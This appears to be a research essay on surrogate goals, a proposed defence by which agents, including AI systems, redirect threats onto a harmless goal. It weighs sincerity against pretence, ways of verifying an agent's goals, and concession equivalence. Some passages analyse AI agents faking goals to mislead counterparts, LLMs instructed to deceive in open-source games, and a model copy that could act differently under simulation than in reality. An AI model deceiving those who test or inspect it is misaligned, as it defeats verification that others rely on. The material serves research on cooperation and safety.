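The idea that an agent can gain by limiting or altering itself predates the work on AI. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls thinking in graduate school that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A negotiator who is free to give way may be pressured to do so, while one who has made retreat impossible leaves the other side to choose between yielding and getting nothing. Schelling then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations and saw the idea at work throughout. A person can also bind themselves by changing their motives, so that they could still retreat but no longer want to.

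The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an extreme example of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. Refusing is dangerous, but so is handing over the gold, because the robber may then kill the whole family to leave no witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him severely irrational for a short time. He begs the robber to kill the children he loves, and when the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber can only flee before the police arrive. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

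Alice's later conduct is less strange than the drugged man's, because once she has the surrogate goal, she pursues all her goals sensibly, including the new one. The drug also works in the opposite way. It frees the man from the robber's threats by making him unresponsive to them, whereas the surrogate goal gives Bob a new threat that Alice will respond to.

The economist Robert Frank argued that ordinary emotions can protect people without any drug. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he describes a thief who covets a $200 briefcase. Taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who believes the owner cares only about money can steal it safely. But if the thief knows the owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner never loses the $300. In a 1987 article, Frank had asked whether a purely self-interested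 person who could choose any utility function would choose one with a conscience.

Evolution might favour a temper for the same reason, even though people don't choose to have one. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton discuss models in which agents act on their preferences while evolution selects those preferences by their effect on fitness. Preferences that differ from fitness can win out in these models, though sometimes only if the strategies that agents may use are restricted. An agent that could follow any strategy might act like an angry person without being angry.

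### A worked example with changed preferences

In the cases so far, one party changes to resist another. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1974 how changed preferences could also help two parties cooperate. Raub's *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations* (1990) generalised the idea to players who change their preferences deliberately. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) illustrates it with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each pair of numbers below, Player 1's payoff comes first.

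| | Original preferences | Adapted preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1 cooperates, Player 2 defects | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects, Player 2 cooperates | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

With the original preferences, a player gets 4 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 by defecting against a defector, so both players defect and get 2. Under the adapted preferences, which Sen called Assurance Game preferences, a player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator (4 instead of 3) but still prefers to defect against a defector (2 instead of 1). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both Nash equilibria, but both players prefer mutual cooperation, so they can reasonably expect each other to cooperate.

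The players act on the payoffs in the right-hand column, but whether adapting was wise depends on those in the left-hand column. If both adapt and cooperate, each gets 3 by its original preferences instead of 2. If only one adapts, the other will still defect. The adapted player expects this and defects too, so both get 2, the same as if neither had adapted. A player therefore loses nothing by adapting alone and gains if the other adapts too.

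These results depend on which preferences the player adopts. A player who came to value cooperation unconditionally would get 1 against an opponent with unchanged preferences, who would get 4. The results also depend on each player seeing what the other prefers. If Player 2 could fake the adapted preferences and then defect, Player 1 would again get 1.

### What the other party gets

All these changes work by altering what the other party can expect to get. Frank's thief doesn't get the briefcase, and Parfit's robber doesn't get the gold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's payoff rises from 2 to 3. A surrogate goal, by contrast, is supposed to leave Bob's prospects almost unchanged and change only what Alice loses if he carries out a threat.

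An agent's opponents can change their goals too. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who get nothing unless they agree on how to divide $100. An agent that changes itself so that it cannot bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but if both agents make this change, neither gets anything. Surrogate goals don't clash in this way. Two agents that threaten each other can both have one, and then neither loses anything it originally valued when the other carries out a threat against the surrogate goal.

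People also tend to resist changes meant to exploit them. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that intuitions about fairness and a desire for retribution commit many people to resisting manoeuvres that clearly leave them worse off, and that others may want a reputation for resisting coercion. They expect a reputation for accepting changes that make nobody worse off to help in most such situations. An opponent therefore has little motive to punish or prevent an agent's adoption of a surrogate goal, though it does have a motive to punish or prevent a new desire for revenge.

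Their main example shows how a change of preferences can leave almost everything as it was. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can send an army to claim the desert or use the army only to defend existing territory. If both claim it, there is war. The countries could instead agree to tell their representatives to raise no army, and to dislike a clash between two unarmed claims as much as they would have disliked war. Judged by what the countries themselves want, the outcomes are:

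| | With armies | Without armies, under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The two situations look alike to the representatives, so they should make the same claims in both. The countries then get what they would have got anyway, except that a clash no longer means war. They don't need to know how likely a clash is. Raub's approach starts from a default outcome that the players can predict, which is that both will defect. In extortion, the target often can't predict whether bargaining will fail, so a change that improves the outcome only when it fails is useful. Aliceland and Bobbesia have to act together, since a country that disarmed alone would be open to invasion. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe games in which one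 party can make such an improvement by changing only its own representative's goals, which is closer to Alice's position.

However, leaving the opponent's payoff alone gives the opponent little reason to find out about the agent's goals. A thief who ignores the owner's temper may end up in court, while a threatener in Clifton's game who ignores the surrogate goal gives up at most 0.1. An agent with a surrogate goal therefore relies on threateners to notice and act on a difference that hardly matters to them.

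## Why pretending to care is not enough

Threateners act on their beliefs about a target, which may be wrong. If Bob is convinced that Alice dreads the platinum sphere, he will threaten to make it even if she never changed her goals, and she can refuse him without risking anything she values. Baumann asks whether Alice might do better just to pretend to care, and answers that Bob could see through the pretence and threaten her life instead. Whether this risk justifies actually changing her goals depends on how well threateners can tell whether an agent really cares.

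### Four cases

The agent either cares about its surrogate goal or pretends to, and the threatener either believes it or doesn't. In the worked example, the agent concedes to 80% of threats at a cost of 10 each, and threateners carry out half of the rest, at a cost of 100 each if they targeted its original goals. By those goals, the average losses per threat are:

| | Threatener believes the agent cares | Threatener doesn't believe it |
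|---|---|---|
| Agent cares | 8 (surrogate threat, usually concedes) | 18 (default threat) |
| Agent pretends | 0 (surrogate threat, always refuses) | 18 (default threat) |

An agent that pretends to care about the surrogate goal and is believed does best, because it never gives in to threats against that goal and doesn't mind if the threatener carries them out. An agent that cares but isn't believed gains nothing from the surrogate goal, but it is no worse off than if it hadn't adopted the goal, apart from the effort of maintaining it.

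In both columns, pretending is at least as good as caring. If the change made no difference to what threateners believed, the agent would have no reason to make it. The case for caring therefore rests on threateners believing sincere agents more often than pretenders. Let b be the chance that a threatener believes a sincere agent, and b* the chance that it believes a pretender. The sincere agent loses 18 − 10b per threat on average and the pretender loses 18 − 18b*, so sincerity is the better choice when

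b > 1.8b*.

In the worked example, the surrogate goal deflects 90% of threats. If the other 10% are not deflected only because threateners don't believe the agent cares about the surrogate goal, b is 0.9 and a sincere agent loses 9 per threat. An agent that only pretends to care loses 18 each time a threatener detects the pretence, so it does better than the sincere agent only if threateners detect it less than half the time.

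Larger threats favour sincerity. If carrying out a default threat did harm of 1,000 instead of 100, an exposed pretender would lose 108, while a sincere agent would lose 18 on average. Pretending would then be better only if threateners saw through it less than one time in six. Surrogate goals are mainly for such large threats, so an agent with a real use for one also has the most to lose from a failed bluff.

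### What a doubtful threatener will accept

In Baumann's models of private information, only the threatener knows what it would gain or lose by carrying out each threat. Here the target has the private information, because it knows whether it cares about spheres and the threatener has to guess. If the threatener believes a target that is only pretending to care, it gets nothing and may have to carry out a pointless threat to protect its reputation.

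Suppose the threatener values the asset it demands at 10 and loses 20 if it carries out a default threat. It gets the asset 80% of the time, for an average gain of 8, and carries out the threat 10% of the time, for an average loss of 2. A default threat is therefore worth 6 to it. A surrogate threat that involves the same loss when carried out is also worth 6, provided the target is certain to be sincere.

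Now let q be the threatener's confidence that the target is sincere, and c the cost of carrying out the surrogate threat. A sincere target concedes 80% of the time and a pretender never does. If the threatener carries out half of all refused threats, the surrogate threat is worth

q(8 − 0.1c) − (1 − q)0.5c.

The threatener will choose it only if this comes to at least 6, which sets an upper limit on c.

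| Confidence that the target is sincere | Highest cost at which the surrogate threat is as attractive |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 99% | 18.5 |
| 95% | 13.3 |
| 90% | 8.6 |
| 80% | 2.2 |
| 75% | 0 |

A threatener that is 90% sure the agent cares about the surrogate goal will threaten that goal only if it would lose less than half as much by carrying out the threat as it would by carrying out a threat against the original goal. If it is less than 75% sure, it won't switch even if it would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, because it would gain less on average than the 6 it expects from threatening the original goal.

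DiGiovanni allows for such doubts with a ratio, α, which is the threatener's loss from carrying out the default threat divided by its loss from carrying out the surrogate threat. In this example, α has to be about 1.5 when the threatener is 95% sure that the agent is sincere, and 2.3 when it is 90% sure. The smaller loss from the surrogate threat only compensates the doubtful threatener for the risk of meeting a pretender, so on average that threatener gains nothing from it. But a threatener that knows the agent is sincere can expect 7.1 instead of 6, and so has more reason to threaten it. Sincere agents therefore have to make themselves easier to extort because pretenders exist.

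An agent can also exaggerate how much it cares. By its original goals, it saves 10 every time it refuses a surrogate threat, so it would like to care about the sphere slightly less than it claims. Even a small difference matters to the threatener. If the threatener knew that the agent conceded to surrogate threats 75% of the time, compared with 80% for default threats, the threatener's loss from carrying out the surrogate threat would have to fall from 20 to 12. At 60%, no reduction would be enough.

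An agent may end up only pretending to care about a surrogate goal without meaning to deceive anyone. Oesterheld and colleagues suspected that a language model instructed to treat burning money as harmful would give in less readily if it knew the threat was a surrogate one, because it could tell that its user would not really be harmed. Such a model would be reasoning correctly about its user's interests, but the effect on the threatener would be the same as if it had lied.

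### When nobody can detect the pretence

If threateners could not detect pretence, pretending would stop working. Suppose they sometimes made surrogate threats anyway. Every agent would then do better to pretend, because an agent that is believed loses 0 if it is pretending and 8 if it is sincere. Threateners who worked this out would expect every surrogate threat to fail, so they would go back to threatening the original goals, and the agent would again lose 18 per threat. An agent that had really changed its goals would fare no better, because threateners could not tell it from the pretenders.

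If most agents had real surrogate goals installed by their developers, a few could get away with pretending, as long as threateners stayed confident enough that the goals were real to make surrogate threats. With a discount that satisfies a threatener who is 90% sure, up to one agent in ten could pretend. But each successful pretender gives others a reason to pretend too, and once more than one in ten do, the surrogate goal stops protecting anyone.

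Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. A firm can gain an advantage by paying its manager to compete aggressively, if rivals see the contract and back off. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that rivals can't see could also work as a commitment. Judged by the Nash equilibria of the game, it can't if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between the firm and its manager, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Rivals don't react to contract terms they can't see, so the firm gains nothing by distorting those terms to influence them.

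Katz expected that these conditions would usually fail, and showed that an unseen contract can then commit the manager. The firm may write some terms purely to motivate the manager or share risk, and those terms may also change how the manager deals with others. For example, rivals might guess that an owner who can't watch a manager at work pays by commission, and so expect the manager to fight for every sale. Similarly, others might believe that an agent has a surrogate goal they can't observe if they know of an independent reason for the agent to have that goal. The platinum sphere is about the worst possible choice here, because Alice picked it for being unrelated to anything else she wants.

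Evolutionary models, in which preferences spread if they bring material success, support the same conclusion. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) found that when players cannot observe one another's preferences, behaviour is stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game played for material success. Unusual preferences then bring no strategic advantage. But as *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) recounts, a strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who alone changed strategy would do worse) may stop being stable even if players only very rarely receive a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences. Pardo added that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable, however often players receive it.

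Nobody in these models chooses their preferences, but a similar contrast appears in the worked example. Suppose threateners can inspect one agent in ten thoroughly and make default threats to all the others. A sincere agent loses 17 per threat on average and a pretender loses 18, so sincerity is better if maintaining it takes away less than 1 per threat. If threateners instead get a weak clue about every agent, one that sincere agents give off 1.1 times as often as pretenders, a threatener that was 50% confident an agent was sincere becomes 52% confident. That is still far below the 75% it needs, so it makes the same default threat as before. Occasional reliable inspections therefore help a sincere agent more than constant weak evidence does.

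### What conduct can show

A surrogate goal has to be credible, but it also should not interfere with the agent's ordinary behavior. Baumann points out that these requirements are incompatible to the extent that behavior is the main evidence of what an agent values. Because Alice never does anything about platinum spheres, Bob cannot tell her apart from someone who only pretends to care about them, or from someone who has never heard of surrogate goals.

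A dormant surrogate goal, which takes effect only when someone makes a threat, is the extreme case. Because it interferes with nothing before then, it leaves no evidence until the first threat arrives, when the threatener has already chosen its target.

One remedy is for the agent to spend money on the surrogate goal in ordinary times. Alice could pay to have platinum foundries monitored, but a pretender could do the same. Being believed saves a sincere agent 10 per threat and a pretender 18, so if monitoring costs both the same, a pretender would pay for it whenever a sincere agent would. Spending distinguishes the two only if it costs the pretender more than 1.8 times as much as it costs the sincere agent, and there is no obvious reason monitoring foundries would.

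Conceding to a surrogate threat is better evidence of sincerity, because a pretender gains only by refusing. Suppose a threatener is 90% sure that an agent is sincere, then sees it refuse one surrogate threat. If a pretender always refuses and a sincere agent refuses 20% of the time, the threatener's confidence falls to 64%, which is too low for any discount to make up for. If refusals become public, a pretender can profit from its bluff only about once.

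A sincere agent that refuses to give in to a threat loses its credibility in the same way. A concession is also weak evidence of sincerity if larger threats lie ahead, because a pretender might accept a loss of 10 now to protect itself against a loss of 1,000 later. Reputation is therefore most useful to agents that face many small threats, and offers little protection against a single enormous one.

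AI systems may find it harder than people to show that they care about a surrogate goal. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda notes that they lack the signs, such as visible anger, that evolution has given people for showing their intentions. Robert Frank's briefcase owner could rely on the thief to recognise a temper, but a machine that dreads platinum spheres has no facial expressions to show its dread. The agenda also says that advanced AI systems probably won't have easily identifiable goals, in which case they too would have to demonstrate their goals by their actions. It suggests modelling the choice of a surrogate goal as a signalling game, in which the agent has to convince distrustful counterparts that it will act on the new goal when threatened.

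### Announcing the change beforehand

Changing an agent's goals can also change whether it wants to be believed. Baumann points out that once Alice minds the sphere, she has strong incentives to keep quiet about it, because anyone who finds out can use it against her. So it is easier for her to publicise the change before she makes it.

How much she wants to keep the surrogate goal secret depends on how easy it is to threaten. After the change, she counts a sphere as being as bad as her own death, so by her new goals she loses 18 on average from a surrogate threat, the same as from a default threat. If the surrogate goal is threatener-neutral, hiding it gains her nothing, since Bob would just threaten her life instead. But if she has made surrogate threats much easier to make, to compensate for her lack of credibility with doubters, publicity will attract additional threats, which gives her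 a reason to conceal the goal.

Before the change, she counts a surrogate threat as a loss of 8 and a default threat as a loss of 18, so she wants everyone to know about it. Her announcement proves little by itself, because someone who was pretending would say the same thing. But she can use the time before the change to make arrangements she might later resist, such as giving outsiders permanent access to her workings. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda raises the related possibility that AI systems that are becoming harder for their overseers to understand might make commitments early, while others can still check them.

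Even a sincere agent could exploit the change if it makes another commitment first. DiGiovanni reports an argument that surrogate goals work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that expects to care about spheres tomorrow could bind itself today to refuse most threats. It has little to fear from refusing because it does not yet care about spheres. When it does come to care as much as it claimed, it will no longer be free to concede. A threatener that confirmed the new goal but overlooked the earlier commitment would make a surrogate threat and get nothing.

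An agent that adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how firmly to bargain has no new reason to be stubborn, because it already cares whether a surrogate threat is carried out. DiGiovanni leaves open whether this is enough to reassure threateners. It might be, if the agent gave a successor the surrogate goal and left all the bargaining to that successor. Threateners could then check the successor's goals without having to establish how the original agent would have bargained if it had never heard of surrogate goals.

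### Testing copies and reading code

Threateners might not have to rely on the agent's conduct if they could examine the agent itself. Baumann suggests that with advanced AI, a threatener might verify the change in goals by running a faithful simulation of its target. It could threaten the copy with the creation of a platinum sphere and see how the copy responded.

A copy that never conceded would be caught within a few trials, but one that conceded slightly too rarely would be harder to detect. Oesterheld and colleagues ran each of their scenarios 20 times to measure how often a model gave in. For a model that gives in 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, yet in the example above a shortfall of only 5 points required a large discount. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 1,600 runs, which may be feasible with software. The greater danger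 is that the copy could tell a simulation from a real threat and concede only in the simulation.

An agent that sincerely gives in to a threat can still mislead a tester into thinking it has a surrogate goal. In preliminary trials, Oesterheld and colleagues found that strong models of the time often gave in to pointless threats as frequently as to real ones, although nobody had given them a surrogate goal. They suspected that the models had learned this from text in which people who make odd threats usually know something about their victims. Someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless you pay, for example, probably has reason to think you would mind. Testers therefore need to compare an agent's responses to real and surrogate threats with its responses to pointless ones. The researchers did this with threats such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. An agent with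 a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned should give in to threats to burn money about as often as to default threats, and ignore threats to bake pizzas.

A threatener could also read the agent's code. Game theorists call a game "open-source" if each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand such programs. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and descriptive class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code replaced by a random string.

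That accuracy would help a threatener, but it wouldn't settle whether an agent is sincere. Suppose the threatener could judge sincerity equally well, identifying both sincere agents and pretenders correctly 88% of the time. If half of all agents were sincere, it could be 88% confident in an agent it judged sincere, and it would accept a surrogate threat if carrying it out reduced its payoff by at most 7. If only a quarter were sincere, it would be only 71% confident and would threaten the original goals instead. Newer models may well read code better, but all the models tested were worse at predicting programs with random elements, and a target that concedes to 80% of threats may be such a program.

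Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Each model could see its opponent's code from the previous round. Some models were told to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceivers took some advantage of the honest players but did not do much better than their opponents. In an evolutionary simulation based on the scores, the purely self-interested players took over in a coin-collecting game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a population of deceivers could be as stable as one of honest cooperators. Readable code limited deception in these games but didn't always eliminate it.

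The programs also relied less on reading each other's code after the first round, as the models increasingly adapted to how their opponents had played. Conduct still mattered even when every program could read the others' code.

Access is usually less complete than in these games. One party may be able to question another without seeing its internal workings, or may know only which company built it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players are back in the ordinary game, as with the undetectable pretender. In the paper's experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible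 in equilibrium and led simulated evolution to select more of it. The game contains no threats, but the result supports the idea that partial inspection can be useful.

An agent can also make itself easier to inspect. Submitted programs are short and readable, unlike the numerical weights of a large neural network. DiGiovanni mentions subagents bound to instructions that others can audit, and the translation software of Oesterheld and colleagues is an example of what they might audit. The model receives only the translated threat, so it has no information that the original was harmless and can't treat it more lightly. A threatener who trusted the software to detect and translate surrogate threats would not need to understand the model's decisions. But the translation can fail. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that the researchers obtained responses for only 55 of their 101 scenarios.

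Inspecting a program doesn't guarantee that its owner will do what the program specifies. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda calls this a "credibility gap" and gives the example of two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but neither can be sure that the other will press the button its code selects. Alice could likewise show Bob a version of herself that dreads platinum spheres and have a different version respond to him.

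### Proving one thing and hiding the rest

An agent has good reason not to let threateners inspect everything about it. If Bob knew exactly how likely Alice was to give in to each demand, he could choose the demand that would get him the most. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests that a target might use a zero-knowledge proof to reveal its surrogate goal without revealing how it will respond to a threat. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a protocol by which one party shows another that a statement is true without disclosing anything else.

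Bob needs proof of concession equivalence, meaning that Alice gives in to surrogate threats as readily as to default threats. Proof that she has the surrogate goal would not show whether she had committed to refusing, and proof of her exact concession rate would reveal too much. If Alice used software that rewrites threats, she would only have to show that it turns every surrogate threat into the corresponding default threat before she decides, and she could keep her decision procedure private.

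*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that a compact proof of this kind would take milliseconds to verify, regardless of the size of the computation behind it, but that generating one would still take a lot of computation. The target would have to do that computation as part of maintaining its surrogate goal. The proof would also cover only the rules encoded in it, and would not establish that a language model's output meant the right thing. It could show that Alice's translation program had run, but not that the program had matched the sphere with a threat to her life instead of, say, a threat to her bicycle.

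Bob would also need the proof to cover the response he would actually get. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* distinguishes evidence that an agent has a certain identity or runs approved code from evidence that a particular request complies with a policy. Similarly, a certificate that Alice has the right program would not show that the program will handle Bob's threat. She would have to commit in advance to responding only through that program. If she did, Bob could count on her response whether or not she dreaded the sphere.

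## What caring about the surrogate goal has to consist in

By the time Bob makes a surrogate threat, the surrogate goal has mostly served its purpose, because he has chosen to threaten Alice with the sphere instead of death. She now only has to respond as he expected. But paying is a loss by her original goals, since it costs her 10 and the sphere would do her no harm. Whatever "really caring" about the sphere amounts to, it has to make her pay anyway, about as often as she would have paid to save her life. Either dread of the sphere or a program that responds to the threat for her might do that.

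### Four ways of caring

Taken most literally, caring about the surrogate goal means having the new final preference V in U′ = U + V. Alice minds the sphere for its own sake, and V counts every sphere the same, no matter who makes it or why. With the weights used so far, an accidental sphere is a loss of 1,000, so lowering the chance of one by one percentage point is worth 10 to her, the same amount she gives up when she pays Bob.

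A dormant surrogate goal avoids this drawback. Baumann describes it in two slightly different ways. In the first, a threat triggers the change in Alice's utility function, so she doesn't care about spheres until Bob makes his demand. She then minds even accidental spheres until something switches V off again. In the second, she minds spheres all along, but only those that someone makes as the result of a threat. She therefore has some reason to discourage such threats even when no one is threatening her, just as she does with threats to her life.

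Either way, Alice has to tell threats from ordinary offers. If she misses a real threat, she will refuse it, and Bob will conclude that she was pretending. She can also mistake an ordinary offer for a threat. For example, a dealer might tell her that unless she buys his platinum, he will sell it to a sculptor who wants to cast a sphere. If she takes that for a threat, she will pay to stop something harmless.

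Dormancy also allows a bolder version, in which the agent opposes something it would want under its original goals. Say Alice would love a public garden opposite her house. If she comes to dread only gardens that people build to punish her, Bob may threaten to build one, and if bargaining fails and he follows through, she gets her garden. If she instead had a standing preference against gardens, she would have to oppose all of them. Baumann calls the bolder version particularly brittle. A faulty threat detector would do more damage here than in the sphere example, because it would turn her against things she wants.

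On the third reading, Alice's preferences don't change. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda mentions that a target could commit itself to acting as if it had a surrogate goal whenever someone threatens it. Alice pays Bob because she arranged in advance to do so. The arrangement determines how much of her behavior follows the surrogate goal. Someone who receives a death threat can call the police or hire a guard, as well as pay or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues tested agents that could only give in or not, and note that an agent able to write to the police would need a further step to work out the matching response to a surrogate threat. If Alice's policy covers only payment, Bob can make his sphere without interference, so that threat is somewhat easier for him to carry out than a threat to kill her.

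Finally, Alice can stay indifferent to the surrogate goal and leave her dealings with Bob to a successor that cares about it. Delegation doesn't determine what form that caring takes, since she could give the successor a final preference, a dormant preference or a binding policy. It works only if the successor controls what Bob wants. If the money is in an account that only Alice can open, Bob gains nothing by threatening the successor and will threaten her instead.

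| | A sphere appears by accident | Bob threatens to make one | Someone could cheaply prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| New final preference | Alice counts it as a loss of 1,000 | She pays as often as she would for her life | She prevents it, whoever would have made it |
| Dormant preference | She is indifferent | She pays as often as she would for her life | She prevents it only if it would carry out a threat |
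| Binding policy | She is indifferent | She pays as often as she would for her life | She does nothing, unless the policy covers prevention |
| Successor that cares | Alice is indifferent; the successor minds if it has a final preference | The successor pays as often as Alice would for her life | The successor acts on whatever goal or policy she gave it |

### Matching conduct

The arrangements agree only about what happens when Bob makes his threat, and that is the only part of the table that affects which threat he chooses. Concession equivalence, the standard that DiGiovanni sets in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, covers only this part. Let S(D, c) be the chance that the agent concedes to a demand D backed by a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener c to carry out, and let O(D, c) be the same chance for an equally credible default threat. An agent is α-concession-equivalent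 if

S(D, c) = O(D, αc) for every demand D.

α is the ratio of the threatener's two costs. If α is 1.25, Alice responds to a surrogate threat that would cost Bob 16 as she would to a death threat that would cost him 20.

The definition refers only to demands, costs, credibility and the chance of conceding. It does not cover what the agent feels, or spheres that nobody has threatened to make. DiGiovanni therefore notes that an agent can meet the definition without broadly changing its preferences. In a surrogate goal in the strict sense, the agent comes to want to avoid the outcome for its own sake. DiGiovanni treats this as one way among others to meet the definition, and a binding policy can meet it just as well.

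The two chances of conceding have to match for every demand, not just on average. Suppose Alice always concedes when a death threat comes with a demand for 5, and concedes 60% of the time when the demand is for 15. If she concedes to 80% of surrogate threats whatever the demand, her average may match, but a threatener who asks for 15 will collect 12 on average instead of 9. The main test in Oesterheld and colleagues' experiments measures this stricter match by averaging the squared difference between the two concession rates in each scenario.

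However, the definition only compares equally credible threats. If Bob has killed before but has never cast metal, Alice may reasonably doubt that he would make the sphere, and so refuse more often when he threatens to make it.

An agent with a sincere preference can still fail to meet this standard. V gives the sphere a single value, which Alice has set to match her death. But Bob might otherwise have threatened only to burn down her house, which she counts as a loss of 200. In that case, she will now give up far more to stop the sphere than she would have to save the house, so Bob has gained leverage. To avoid this, she needs different surrogate threats to match the different default threats, such as a small sphere for the house and a large one for her life.

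An agent's utility function doesn't always determine how often it concedes. Alice may pay 80% of the time partly because fear of death clouds her judgement, or because her family urges her to, and adding V to her goals would reproduce neither influence. A policy of answering each surrogate threat as she would have answered the corresponding death threat would reproduce the effects of these and any other influences. This may better fit the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, in which a representative should be as likely to give in as the target would have been.

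However, a preference may be easier for others to check than a policy. To trust the policy, Bob has to know what Alice would have done if he had threatened her life, which he will never see. If a successor with the surrogate goal does all the bargaining, he may only have to check its goals. But the influence of Alice's family suggests that this may not be enough, because two agents with the same goals can still bargain differently.

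Whichever arrangement Alice chooses, Bob also has to know what to threaten. Baumann considers an indirect surrogate goal, where Alice would care about whatever surrogate goal she would choose if she could work out all the details. She then wouldn't have to specify one, but nobody can threaten a goal that is still undetermined. Unless Bob can work out what she would choose, he will go back to threatening her life.

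### How much to care

Proposals differ on how strongly the agent should care about the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues have it care exactly as much as it does about the original goal, partly because they expect this to be harder to implement than a version that also makes the agent less willing to concede to default threats. The introduction to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda has a successor care slightly more about the new goal. The Effective Altruism Foundation's version keeps the concern equal and makes the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for the threatener, as the cost ratio in the definition above does.

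To compare them, we can use the threatener from the previous section, who values the asset at 10, loses 20 by carrying out a default threat and carries out half the threats that the target refuses. We also assume that caring slightly more raises the agent's concession rate from 80% to 81%.

| | Concession rate | Threatener's cost of carrying it out | Average value to the threatener | Agent's average loss by its original goals |
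|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threat | 80% | 20 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Surrogate threat, equal concern | 80% | 20 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Surrogate threat, slightly greater concern | 81% | 20 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Surrogate threat, equal concern, cheaper threat | 80% | 18 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

Greater concern and a less burdensome threat each give the threatener an extra 0.2. Greater concern does so partly by making the agent worse off, while a less burdensome threat only reduces the threatener's own losses.

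These figures hold the demand fixed. In Baumann's model of bargaining, a fully credible threat secures a concession of

R = (T − C)/2,

where T is the harm the target fears and C is what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. Adding a unit to T therefore raises the concession by as much as taking a unit off C. But T is usually much larger than C when the threat is a terrible one, so a small percentage of it is a lot. If Alice fears the sphere 1% more than a death she counts as a loss of 1,000, the concession grows by 5. Reducing Bob's cost from 20 to 18 adds only 1.

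If Alice's greater concern about the sphere is a final preference, with the sphere's existence rated 1,010 for badness and her death 1,000, she would also rather die than let the sphere exist. An enemy could then demand her life by threatening to make one, and she would have reason to agree. A threat that merely takes less effort carries no such risk, as long as she doesn't consider the sphere worse than death.

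Yudkowsky considered the opposite adjustment while trying to repair the patch described earlier, in which an AI treats a certain string on a piece of paper as the worst of all events. The AI would instead disvalue something that was going to happen at least once anyway, and only enough to make a small effort to prevent it. This keeps the new goal from taking over the AI's ordinary conduct, but a weight that low would not deflect extortion. If Alice assigns the sphere a disvalue of only 50, Bob can get more out of her by threatening her life. A standing preference has to be strong enough to attract threats, so she can limit its effect on her everyday conduct only by choosing something that rarely happens or is easy to prevent. A dormant preference or a binding policy can be as strong as she likes, because it has no effect until someone threatens her.

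### Whether an agent can care because caring is useful

All of Alice's reasons for caring about the sphere concern the effects of caring, not anything bad about platinum. Philosophers call considerations like hers the wrong kind of reason for an attitude. If someone offers you a fortune to admire a dull painting, you have an excellent reason to make yourself admire it, but the offer doesn't make the painting any more admirable. Some philosophers conclude that the money is only a reason to make yourself admire the painting, not a reason to admire it. Others think it is a reason to admire the painting, but one that people can't respond to directly. On both views, you would find it hard to start admiring the painting just because of the offer.

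*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a well-known example of the same difficulty with intentions. An eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will reach your account hours before the time for drinking. You can keep it without drinking the toxin. When the afternoon comes, you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Since you already know this, you can't sincerely intend to drink. Planning to form the intention now and change your mind after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

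Kavka's explanation is that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and people can't intend something just because intending it would benefit them, any more than they can believe something just because believing it would. If caring works the same way, Alice could accept every premise of the argument for a surrogate goal and still be unable to care about the sphere.

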